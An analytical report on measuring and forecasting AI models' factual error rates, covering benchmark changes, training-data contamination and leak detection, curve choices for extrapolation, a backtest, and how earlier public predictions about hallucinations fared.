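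Updating a test can change the gaps between models' error rates, and so the trend, without changing the models' ranking. Error rates of 40%, 20% and 10% put three models in the same order as 40%, 38% and 36%, but errors halve from one model to the next in the first case and barely fall in the second. So when a test maker reports that "rankings are largely unchanged" after an update, a forecaster learns almost nothing about whether the old trend still holds.

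### A change in the instructions

Epoch AI changed its version of Haas and colleagues' test on 27 August 2026 but kept the same questions. Until then, it had sent each model only the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2% of the time. A low score could therefore reflect either a lack of knowledge or a tendency not to guess.

Generality Labs, which had recommended the change, helped develop a short text to follow each question. The text begins, "This is a guessing game, not a test", and asks for a single best guess. Epoch AI chose the wording after testing 12 models on all 1,000 questions, with each of nine candidate instructions and with no instruction. Among the models Epoch AI retested, average abstention fell from 15% to under 1%. It retired the scores from before the change.

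The older scores are still accurate measurements, but no single correction can convert them into scores under the new instruction. If guessing leaves a model's other answers unchanged, its new accuracy must lie between its old accuracy and its old accuracy plus its abstention rate. That range is 2 points wide for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its old score remains usable, but 82 points wide for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose old score barely narrows down the new one.

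The change affects wrong answers far more than accuracy. When researchers told GPT-5-mini to guess on SimpleQA, only about 9% of the extra answers were right. If the same held for Epoch AI's models, the 14 or so extra answers per hundred questions would add about 1 correct answer and 13 wrong ones. A chart of the wrong-answer share that ran through August 2026 would then show a 13-point jump even though no model had changed. For a model like Haiku 4.5, the jump could exceed 70 points. AA-Omniscience's instructions encourage models not to answer when unsure, so its wrong-answer shares don't belong on the same trend line as Epoch AI's either.

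Results can differ even between testers who use the same questions. OpenAI's published figures give o4-mini an F-score of 24 on SimpleQA, while Haas and colleagues' figures imply 20.5. Different graders or settings could explain the gap, which is larger than the change in o4-mini's score between the two versions of the test.

### Checklist for two points on one trend line

Before drawing a line between two error rates, a forecaster should check the following:

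- Do both rates use the same formula, with the same treatment of abstentions?
- Did both models answer the same version of the test? If not, have several similar models taken both versions?
- Did the test maker use either model, or a close relative, to choose the questions?
- Is the lower error rate at least several times the share of wrong or outdated keys?
- Did both models receive the same instruction about guessing?
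- Did the same tester use the same grader and comparable settings?
- Is the difference larger than the sampling error plus any uncertainty from joining versions?

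## How much does contamination distort the trend?

*Contamination* means that a test's questions and answers are in a model's training data. It probably explains little of the fall in wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, because most of that test's questions are private and the fall is large. It is a bigger concern for SimpleQA, which is entirely public, and for some open models. Contamination misleads forecasters most when it affects only newer models, because the drop in errors it causes then looks like progress.

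### What counts as contamination in a memory test

A mathematics test should contain problems the model has never seen, but a closed-book factual test can't avoid familiar material, because a model can know when *Cry Pretty* went gold only if it has read the date somewhere. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, handles this by searching the web for each question and flagging it only if a page contains the question itself, not just the knowledge needed to answer it.

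How a model learned the answers matters because a test of a thousand questions is only a sample of the millions of facts that people might ask about. A model that learned half of the answers from ordinary pages has probably learned many similar facts too, but if it memorised the answer key, its score is no guide to what else it knows.

If the source page was in the training text, a correct answer is legitimate, but the score can still slightly overstate accuracy in real use. Haas and colleagues note that every original SimpleQA question comes with at least two reference URLs, most often including Wikipedia. If a developer repeats Wikipedia often in training, the model will improve more on SimpleQA than on questions about subjects Wikipedia doesn't cover.

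If the test questions and answers themselves were in a model's training text, its score is inflated, though not always by much. *Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes between a model that has stored a test item and one whose answer changes because of it. A leaked question doesn't change the score if the model would have answered it correctly anyway.

Developers can also train on generated questions that resemble the test. Practice on a wide range of facts may improve recall or abstention, so that part of the gain carries over to users, but practice on the test's own sources helps mainly with the test. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that deleting exact copies of test questions leaves paraphrases, discussions and synthetic data that may still point to the right answer.

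Finally, a developer can tune a model for the test's format. A model might learn to abstain on short questions about obscure facts without becoming more careful in long answers, so a forecast based on the test would underestimate errors in everyday use. In a programming example from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of a set of familiar tasks, but only 62.5% after small changes to their requirements or starting code. Some of that drop could be because the changed tasks were harder.

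### What a 10% leak does to the halving time

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that contamination makes the apparent rate of progress on a test diverge from the actual rate. The size of the effect depends on which models had access to leaked questions. Suppose a model line's share of wrong answers falls from 40% to 20% in 12 months. Then suppose 10% of the questions leak, and a model with access to them answers them all correctly.

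| Case | Measured wrong-answer share | Fitted halving time |
|---|---|---|
| No leak | 40% → 20% | 12 months |
| Random 10% leaks to the newer model | 40% → 18% | 10.4 months |
| Random 10% leaks to both models | 36% → 18% | 12 months |
| The newer model would have got all the leaked questions wrong | 40% → 10% | 6 months |
| Random 10% leaks to the newer model, no real progress | 40% → 36% | 79 months |

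A random leak of 10% multiplies the wrong-answer share by 0.9. If the leak affects both models equally, this factor cancels and the halving time is correct. If it affects only the newer model, it adds log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 of a halving, however much the model improved. The distortion is therefore largest over short periods and in slow trends. Over three years with three real halvings, the fitted halving time would be 11.4 months instead of 12.

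Extrapolation makes the mistake larger. A forecaster who saw the fall from 40% to 18% and projected it three more years would predict that 1.6% of answers will be wrong, when the true trend leads to 2.5%.

A random leak of benchmark answers doesn't change the AA hallucination rate, because it reduces wrong answers and abstentions by the same proportion. Such a leak also can't explain the sharp falls in wrong answers with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, because it would have raised their accuracy, which did not change.

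### How to detect a leak

The most direct way to detect contamination is to look for the test questions in the training text. Outsiders can't do this for closed models, so they search the web instead, which misses paraphrases and pages that are hard to find. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined six models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. In science and technology subjects, the share of material that tests of the models' behaviour flagged for signs of memorisation was about 38 percentage points higher than the share flagged by a web search. Earlier work reviewed in *FictionalQA* (2025) found that fairly small amounts of copied or rephrased test material in the training text can inflate scores.

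Rewording a question may expose a model that memorised the original sentence, but in a test of factual recall it can also miss contamination or suggest it where there is none. A model that learned the fact from a leaked question may still answer the reworded version correctly. Failing the reworded version doesn't prove that a model saw the test, since Calderon and colleagues found that even strong models often can't recall facts they have stored.

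Some methods look for knowledge of the test itself:

- *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses a check in which a model has to reconstruct parts of a multiple-choice question, such as the exact wording of a wrong option. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience have no options, so that version doesn't work on them.
- *Excess Separability* describes a check that compares how probable a model finds the test in its published order and in shuffled orders. A preference for the published order shows that the model has seen the file. The check misses questions that leaked one at a time or as paraphrases.

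Newly written questions can't have leaked, but they have to match the old ones in difficulty. For a memory test, that means asking about facts of similar age and obscurity. Questions about last month's events would mainly measure when a model's training data ended.

A forecaster can also look for scores that don't fit a model's other results. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 22 points above GPT-5's on SimpleQA and 15 points above it on AA-Omniscience, where most questions were private. Most of its lead in knowledge therefore seems real. This method misses leaks that affect every test or every model, and it can wrongly flag a model that is better at one kind of question.

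### Public and private questions on AA-Omniscience

The best check available is to compare models' scores on public and private questions of the same kind, because a contaminated model should do better on the public ones. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models when it launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026. The correlation between the models' net scores on the two sets was 0.991, and scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

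The timing weakens the close match as evidence against contamination, because Artificial Analysis had just replaced version 1's 600 public questions with a new public set. If the new questions first became public in October, the 86 models had little or no chance to train on them. The match would then show mainly that the two sets are equally hard, which makes it a useful baseline for later models, including Claude Fable 5.2. A better test of past leakage would compare the 600 older public questions with the 5,400 that stayed private, using models trained after the 600 appeared.

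An average over 86 models can also hide contamination in one of them, because a single model with a 10-point advantage on the public questions would move the mean difference by only 0.12 points. But a gap of 6 to 8 points for a single model could be random variation if the new public set also has 600 questions.

Even a perfect match can't rule out practices that raise scores equally on both sets, such as training on similar questions from the same sources or tuning for the format. Private questions also reach a developer's servers whenever a tester runs one of its closed models. If the developer then trained on them, both sets would be contaminated and the comparison would show no difference.

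Artificial Analysis nevertheless relies on private questions to prevent gaming. In September 2026, it doubled the weight of private test material in its general index to 40%, and it counts AA-Omniscience as private.

### Evidence of leaks in particular models

Epoch AI suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct is contaminated on Haas and colleagues' SimpleQA Verified. That suspicion justifies leaving the model out of a trend line, but it isn't enough to estimate how much, if any, of its score is due to contamination. A study covered by The Decoder concluded that Alibaba's earlier Qwen2.5 relied heavily on memorised data in mathematics tests. This is weak evidence about Qwen3-Max-Instruct because it concerns an older model and a different subject.

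*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* has much stronger evidence about four open *base models*, which have only been pretrained. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. A base model normally continues with more questions in the same format. Some of these models wrote out other questions from the test, with the correct answers. The table shows the share of each test that leaked this way.

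| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 0.3% | < 0.1% | 0.3% | < 0.1% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GPQA-Main (advanced science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |

TriviaQA is the most similar of these benchmarks to SimpleQA, and the study found almost no leakage from it, although it has been public since 2017. That is reassuring, but the method counts only exact copies, so it can't prove that the training data were clean. The study didn't cover SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience.

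The researchers also recalculated each model's scores with every leaked question marked wrong. Across 20 tests, ERNIE-5.5-Flash's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only 1.5 points and Hy3-preview lost 1.3.

These adjusted scores exaggerate the effect of the leaks because they count every leaked question as wrong, and a model would have answered some of those correctly without the leak. ERNIE-5.5-Flash's score on OpenBookQA fell from 98.6% to 14.2%, but only 14.6% of the questions had no detected leak, so the model answered about 97% of those correctly. Either those questions had also leaked without being detected, or the leaks barely raised the model's score.

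### Answers found through search

A model with web access can find the answers to a test while taking it, even if they were never in its training data. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three search agents from the company Perplexity. On about 1% of SimpleQA questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets.

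Two of the agents answered all of those questions correctly, about 7 points better than on the rest, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even if the difference was real, a 7-point gain on 1.2% of the questions would raise the overall score by less than 0.1 points. The true effect could be larger, because the researchers looked only for copies on Hugging Face. Test makers often mark their files with a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that helps developers exclude the files from training. Han and colleagues found that some people who reposted tests had removed the string.

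Leaks are far more common on older medical tests. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset. But it scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaks can have raised its score very little.

Wang and colleagues also tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams. It retrieved the answer to about a quarter of the questions. Its accuracy was 87% overall and about 85% on the questions without a leaked answer, as calculated from their figures. They estimate that such leaks raised scores by up to 4% across their six tests.

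Some of these leaks may be legitimate uses of search. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on MedQA but had a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, a test built from PubMed articles. The pages it found may have been the source articles, which a good search tool should find.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) shows that search tests can also be too easy because models already know the facts they are supposed to look up. Checks for leaked questions can't detect this knowledge, which would be legitimate on a closed-book test.

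### How large the effect is likely to be

For leading closed models on AA-Omniscience, the number of published questions roughly limits how much ordinary leaks could distort the trend. Jackson and colleagues released 600 questions, 10% of version 1. GPT-5, which came out before those questions were public, answered 49% of the test wrongly, and GPT-5.5, which came out afterwards, answered 37% wrongly. If GPT-5.5 had memorised all 600, and they were as hard as the rest, it would have answered about 41% wrongly without the leak. The error rate's halving time between the two models would then be about 32 months instead of 20.

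That is a worst case, but it shows how much a modest leak could distort a slow trend. It would barely affect Google's fall from 53% to under 4%, which is more than three and a half halvings. A modest random leak also couldn't produce the rise in accuracy from 67% with Fable 5.1 to 79% with Fable 5.2. More than a third of the questions would have to leak, even before allowing for the harder version of the test. Training on similar questions could have contributed to either improvement, but we can't tell by how much from the available data.

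SimpleQA has no private questions that could put a limit on the effect of contamination, so small gains on it are weak evidence of progress for any recent model. Among open models, the evidence so far suggests that contamination differs widely between developers, so a single correction for all of them would be unreliable. Closed models may look less contaminated partly because outsiders can't run the same tests on their base versions.

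## How can future error rates be forecast, and how did earlier forecasts turn out?

If the trend on AA-Omniscience continues, the leading model will have a wrong-answer share of about 6% in November 2027, half of today's 12%. Forecasts from the same leaderboard range from under 1% to 19%, depending on which models the forecaster compares. A realistic range is about 1% to 12%. It is this wide mainly because developers can change how often a model declines to answer between releases. Public forecasts since 2023 have rarely specified how errors would be measured, and the two whose deadlines have passed were too optimistic.

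### Four curves through the same two points

The worked example starts with Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025), which had the best net score when AA-Omniscience launched and answered about 31% of the questions wrongly. It ends with Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026), which leads the current Artificial Analysis leaderboard and answers about 12% wrongly. In the formulas below, *W* is the share of questions answered wrongly, *W*₀ is its starting value and *t* is the number of months since August 2025.

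**A straight line** subtracts the same number of percentage points every month:

*W*(*t*) = *W*₀ − *bt*

A fall of 19 points in 15 months makes *b* about 1.27 points per month. At that pace, the leading model's error rate would reach zero around the end of August 2027 and −3% by November, which is impossible. Any falling straight line eventually crosses zero, at *t* = *W*₀/*b*. A straight line can work for a few months while error rates are high, but it fails when they are low, which is when people most want a forecast.

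**Constant proportional decline** removes the same fraction of the remaining errors every month, so the rate never reaches zero:

*W*(*t*) = *W*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *h* is the halving time. If the share falls from *W*₀ to *W*₁ in *t* months, then *h* = *t* / log₂(*W*₀/*W*₁). In the example, log₂(31/12) is about 1.37, so the halving time is 15/1.37, or about 11 months. Twelve months after Fable 5.2, the share would be 5.6%.

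This curve also fails when extended backwards. Doubling 31% every 11 months gives 62% for September 2024 and 124% for October 2023, but an error rate can't exceed 100%.

**A logistic curve** stays between 0% and 100% at both ends, because it puts the straight line through the logarithm of the odds:

ln(*W* / (1 − *W*)) = *α* − *βt*

The odds of a wrong answer were 31 to 69 for Opus 4.1 and are 12 to 88 for Fable 5.2, so they halved about every 9 months. On a logistic curve, the forecast error rate for November 2027 is 5.0%. At low error rates, the odds nearly equal the rate, so the curve behaves much like proportional decline.

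**A curve with a floor** assumes that some share *f* of the measured errors will never go away, for instance because the answer key is wrong:

*W*(*t*) = *f* + (*W*₀ − *f*) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

| Curve | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −3% | −18% |
| Constant proportional decline | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Logistic | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Decline towards a 3% floor | 6.6% | 4.5% |

All four curves pass through both results, so the results can't show which curve is right. The three curves other than the straight line give forecasts that differ by less than 2 percentage points a year ahead. Rounding adds about as much uncertainty. Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score are rounded to whole numbers, so its wrong-answer share could be anywhere from about 11% to 13%, which puts the proportional forecast anywhere from 4.8% to 6.5%.

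### Which models to compare

The choice of models changes the forecast far more than the choice of curve. The table gives forecasts based on several pairs of models, assuming a constant proportional decline and counting time in whole months. The "flagship" row compares the lowest share of wrong answers among the top models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025 with the lowest among their top models now.

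| Models | Start | End | Halving time | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong-answer share** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to Fable 5.2 | 31% | 12% | 11 months | 6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2 | 28% | 12% | 17 months | 7% |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 49% | 37% | 20 months | 19% |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 49% | ≤ 21% | ≤ 11 months | ≤ 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon | 53% | < 4% | < 5 months | < 1% |
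| Lowest flagship: Opus 4.1 to Gemini 4 Carbon | 31% | < 4% | < 5 months | < 1% |
| **AA hallucination rate** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to Fable 5.2 | 48% | 57% | rising | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon | 87% | 4% | 4 months | < 1% |

The two measures have moved in opposite directions for Anthropic's models. The share of wrong answers has fallen by more than half, while the AA hallucination rate has risen and would reach 65% next November if the trend continued. Both are possible because Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly than Opus 4.1, but on the questions it doesn't get right, it gives a wrong answer instead of declining slightly more often than Opus 4.1 does.

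The wrong-answer share also fell unevenly across successive record holders on the net score. It was 31% for Opus 4.1, 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 22% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, at most 21% for GPT-6 Astra and about 12% for Fable 5.2. Starting from Gemini 3 Pro instead of Opus 4.1 shortens the halving time from 11 months to 7 and lowers the forecast from 5.6% to 3.6%.

A forecaster also has to keep the model's settings constant. In the March 2026 leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5.1 answered 32% of questions wrongly with high reasoning effort, half its 64% rate with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.2 gave more wrong answers at its highest effort (45%) than at medium effort (38%). Mixing settings in a series can therefore create an apparent improvement as large as a generation of progress, or hide a real improvement of that size.

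### Forecasting knowledge and guessing separately

The wrong-answer share is the product of two quantities with different histories:

*W* = *U* × *H*

*U* is the share of questions not answered correctly, and *H* is the AA hallucination rate. If both change at constant proportional rates, those rates simply add:

1/*h*(*W*) = 1/*h*(*U*) + 1/*h*(*H*)

From Opus 4.1 to Fable 5.2, *U* fell from 64% to 21%, a halving time of 9.3 months. *H* rose at a pace that would double it in about 60 months, so its term in the sum is negative. The sum is 1/9.3 − 1/60 ≈ 1/11, which gives the same 11-month halving time as before.

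The forecast of 5.6% for November 2027 assumes an accuracy of about 91% and a hallucination rate of 65%. With the same accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 4%, only 0.3% of answers would be wrong.

### Prediction from a general capability index

Accuracy on factual tests rises with general ability, so a forecaster can also predict the ability of future models and convert it into an error rate. Epoch AI measures general ability on its Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

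Epoch AI fits a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that led the index when they came out, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. A straight line is less of a problem here because the index has no ceiling or floor. To get a prediction interval, Epoch AI refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the index, then adds the usual scatter of models around the line. The forecast for mid-November 2026 is 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. By mid-August 2026, when the data end, the line had risen to 164, but no later model had beaten Fable 5's score of 162.

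Eighteen leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, released between August 2024 and July 2026, have both an index score and complete results on the first version of AA-Omniscience. A regression on these models gives

accuracy ≈ 44 + 1.28 × (index − 150)

A model's general ability predicts how much it knows but barely predicts whether it will guess. The index explains 85% of the variation in the models' accuracy, compared with only 21% of the variation in their wrong-answer share and 2% of the variation in their hallucination rate. GPT-5 gave 17 more wrong answers per hundred questions than GPT-5.1, although the two differ by less than half a point on the index.

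The two trends together predict an accuracy of 67% for November 2026, or 75% at the top of Epoch AI's interval. Fable 5.2 scored 79%, on a version of the test that is harder for most models. It may be further above the capability trend than the interval allows, or its factual accuracy may be unusually high for its general ability.

Converting the predicted accuracy into a share of wrong answers requires a hallucination rate. The 18 models' rates range from 36% to 91%, which gives a share between 12% and 30%. Fable 5.2's share is at the bottom of that range, and Gemini 4 Carbon's is far below it.

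### A test on the models since mid-2026

A forecaster can test a method by fitting the curve without the latest results, then comparing its predictions with them. By June 2026, 17 leading models from the three developers had AA-Omniscience results. Fitting a constant proportional decline in wrong-answer share to all 17 gives a halving time of about 25 months, more than twice the 11 months in the worked example. Release date explains only 29% of the variation in the logarithm of the wrong-answer share.

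The table compares this fit and its 90% prediction interval with the models released since. The third column uses only two points, Opus 4.1 at 31% and Fable 5 at 22%, which give a halving time of 20 months.

| Model | Fit to 17 models | Two-point forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 27% (16–46%) | 21% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 26% (15–44%) | 20% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 26% (15–44%) | 20% | ≤ 21% |
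| Gemini 4 Carbon (October) | 25% (15–44%) | 19% | < 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 25% (14–43%) | 19% | 12% |

The forecasts held up reasonably well until September. Then the error rates of two models in a row fell below the 90% interval, Fable 5.2's narrowly and Carbon's by a factor of more than three. Both models were tested on the harder version 1.1, so the misses were probably larger than they look.

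The two models beat the forecast for different reasons. Fable 5.2 improved on Fable 5.1 mainly by answering more questions correctly. Its higher accuracy alone would have cut wrong answers from 24% to about 15%, and guessing less often reduced them further to 12%. Carbon's accuracy is at most about 65%. If it guessed as readily as Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would answer at least 17% of the questions wrongly, so most of its improvement came from abstaining.

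The 90% interval was too narrow partly because it treated each model as an independent draw around one trend line. Models from the same developer share training methods, so a change in those methods can shift the error rates of a whole product line at once. The interval was also based on past scatter, so it left out changes larger than any in the past data.

### Why abstention breaks smooth curves

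The wrong-answer share has mostly moved in a few large steps, whereas a smooth curve suits a quantity that improves through many small gains. For Anthropic's models, in order of release, the shares are 28%, 31%, 32%, 33%, 20%, 22%, 24%, 24% and 12%. From one release to the next, the share fell only twice, with Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.2, and rose five times, sometimes by just a point.

As a result, the estimated halving time depends heavily on the last model in the series. Measured from Opus 4.1 to Fable 5.1, it is about 35 months. Fable 5.2 came out two months later, and including it lowers the estimate to 11 months. A forecaster using the earlier estimate would have expected Anthropic's next model to get about 23% of the questions wrong.

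Post-training can raise or lower a model's abstention rate within a single release, as it probably did with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Forecasters therefore can't tell from past scores whether a developer's next model will abstain more or less often.

The gains from abstention are also limited. Lowering the hallucination rate from 50% to 4% halves the wrong-answer share 3.6 times. Once a model has reached 4%, more abstention can remove only the few remaining wrong answers. Extrapolating Google's halving time of about four months assumes that the rate will fall by the same proportion next year, from 4% to about 0.3%. Knowledge has more room to improve, since Carbon still fails to answer at least a third of the questions correctly.

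### A range for November 2027

It is safer to forecast accuracy from its trend and to treat the hallucination rate as a set of scenarios. The table does this for a model that starts from Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79%. The slow pace is OpenAI's from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and Google's from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost the same. The middle pace is predicted from the capability index, using the log odds of a correct answer in the regression. The fast pace is Anthropic's from Opus 4.1 to Fable 5.2. The three hallucination rates are those of Gemini 4 Carbon, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

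| Accuracy in November 2027 | Hallucination rate 4% | 57% | 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% (slow) | 0.5% | 7% | 12% |
| 89% (middle) | 0.4% | 6% | 10% |
| 91% (fast) | 0.3% | 5% | 8% |

The forecast varies by a factor of more than 20 across a row and about 1.5 down a column, so better data on how fast models learn facts would narrow it very little.

A sensible central estimate is that the model with the best net score in November 2027 will have a wrong-answer share of about 5% or 6%. The share seems roughly 80% likely to fall between 1% and 12%, though that probability is a judgement, since one backtest with five models can't establish it. A result of 12% would mean no improvement on Fable 5.2, which is plausible because Anthropic's models have gone a year without lasting improvement before. The lower end is above the 0.3% in the table because earlier record holders on the net score have tended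 to guess.

The range would be different for the most cautious flagship model. Carbon's error rate is already below 4%, so a forecast for that series should run from near zero to about 4%, with some allowance for a higher rate in case Google decides that the model abstains too much.

### Expert and market forecasts

People can use information that a curve leaves out, such as a developer's stated plans or a leaked test result. A prediction market or a forecasting platform combines many such judgements into one probability. The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities of 55% and 90% that the leading model's wrong-answer share will be below 6%. Their scores are 0.20 and 0.01 if it is,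 and 0.30 and 0.81 if it isn't. Confidence improves the score only when the forecaster is right, so over many questions forecasters do best by stating their true probabilities.

These methods need a question with only one possible answer, which is hard to write for error rates. A question about OpenAI's launch figure for GPT-6 Astra would have had one answer in the early afternoon (4.2%) and another by evening (2%). Changing the grader can also change the answer. In June 2026 The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 55% for Claude Fable 5. By September, after its graders had changed, Artificial Analysis gave the same model a rate of 63.6%. A question on whether Fable 5's rate was below 60% would have resolved yes in June and no in September.

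The wrong-answer share was much more stable. The figures imply that accuracy rose from 61% in June to 65% in September, while the wrong-answer share went from 21% to 22%. The new grader probably accepted as correct some answers that the old one had marked as partly correct. That lowers *U* and raises *H*, and the two changes nearly cancel in their product, the wrong-answer share. This stability is a practical reason to forecast the wrong-answer share rather than the AA hallucination rate.

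A good forecasting question therefore specifies the formula, the test version, the model or the rule for choosing it, the reasoning setting and the date for checking the leaderboard. It also needs a rule for what happens if the version changes before that date. A question from early 2026 that named only AA-Omniscience, without a version, would now be open to dispute because the test has moved to version 1.1.

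### Suleyman and Altman in 2023

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, wrote on Twitter that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". In the same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in India that the problem would be in a much better place in "a year and a half, two years", and that people would no longer be talking about it by then. Neither specified how hallucinations would be measured or gave a probability for his forecast.

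Suleyman's prediction was wrong on most measures, even if "by 2025" means the end of that year. The flagship models of late 2025 gave wrong answers to more than 30% of AA-Omniscience questions. In the European Broadcasting Union's study that October, 20% of chatbot answers about the news had major accuracy problems. OpenAI reported a much better figure for GPT-5 thinking, with major false claims in 4.8% of responses, but that is still far from elimination. The prediction came closest to being right on easy tasks. The best models had error rates around 1% on Vectara's original set of short articles, and GPT-5 with search answered about 95% of SimpleQA correctly.

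Altman's deadline fell between December 2024 and June 2025. The first half of his prediction is too vague to score, because "much better" sets no threshold and no published series measured ChatGPT's errors in the same way at the time of the prediction and at the deadline. Errors were common at the deadline. GPT-4o, which most ChatGPT users had at the time, made a major false claim in about a fifth of its responses, even with browsing.

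The second half clearly failed. In April 2025, OpenAI itself reported that o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 on PersonQA. Two years after Altman's remark, Schwarz (2025) argued in *AI Hallucinations Are Getting Worse. What Can We Do About It?* that the problem was growing.

### Nielsen's straight line to zero

In 2025 the usability expert Jakob Nielsen, in *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, made one of the few forecasts with a named measure and a date. Nielsen fitted a straight line to the hallucination rates of 72 models with known release dates from Vectara's summarisation leaderboard. The line fell by 3 percentage points a year and reached zero in February 2027. A second line, fitted to 62 models with known or estimated sizes, fell by 3 points for every tenfold increase in parameters and reached zero at about 10 trillion, a size that Nielsen also expected models to reach around 2027.

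Nielsen didn't take the zero literally, noting that a regression line is not a true predictor, especially with such scattered data, and that the last edge cases are always harder than people expect. Nielsen predicted instead that hallucinations would probably be an insignificant issue in most domains by 2027.

These data show the flaw in the straight line described above. A line that falls 3 points a year and reaches zero in February 2027 implies an average rate of about 6% in early 2025. But OpenAI's o3-mini already had a rate of 0.8% at its high reasoning setting, and at the same slope its successors would have reached zero in about three months. If the average instead kept falling by the same proportion as in early 2025, it would be about 2.2% in February 2027.

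The line also describes the average of all models on the leaderboard, large and small, so it can fall because developers stop submitting weak models, even if the best ones don't improve. The two regressions are not independent evidence for 2027, since they use the same leaderboard and newer models tend to be larger.

Nielsen's deadline is still two months away, but the series ended early, when Vectara switched to harder articles in November 2025. Rates were much higher on the new set, which shows that low rates on the old articles were a poor guide to rates on harder documents. The increase doesn't refute the forecast, because the test changed. The size trend also looks weaker on the new set, where a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had the lowest rate.

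The broader prediction looks doubtful, at least for long answers. In HalluHard, published in February 2026, about 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's output failed the checks even with web search.

### The claim that errors were getting worse

Schwarz wrote in June 2025 that hallucination rates had fallen steadily since ChatGPT launched but now seemed to be rising, citing o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Schwarz thought reinforcement learning was probably the cause. A model can get its reward faster by recalling a fact than by looking it up, so training may teach it to read less and rely more on an unreliable memory.

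The article also gives per-step error rates for models working as agents. GPT-4 Turbo hallucinated in 1.9% of steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 1.4% and DeepSeek-R1 in 15.9%. Schwarz writes that the rate "barely budged" between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It fell by 26%, which corresponds to a halving time of two to three years. The gain matters more in long tasks. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one in 50 steps would fall from 62% to 51%.

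The claim was right about o3. AA-Omniscience later showed OpenAI's wrong-answer share rising from 45% with o1 to 54% with o3. But the claim was out of date as a description of the trend within two months. GPT-5 thinking, released in August 2025, made about a third as many false claims as o3 in ChatGPT conversations, and no later OpenAI flagship in the AA-Omniscience results has had as high a wrong-answer share as o3.

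DeepSeek-R1 did far worse than other models in Schwarz's agent tasks, but on closed-book questions it did better than DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model it was built on. On the leaderboard by Jackson and colleagues, V3 got 67% of the questions wrong and R1 got 62% wrong. An updated R1 got 58% wrong in May 2025, and DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning got 54% wrong that December.
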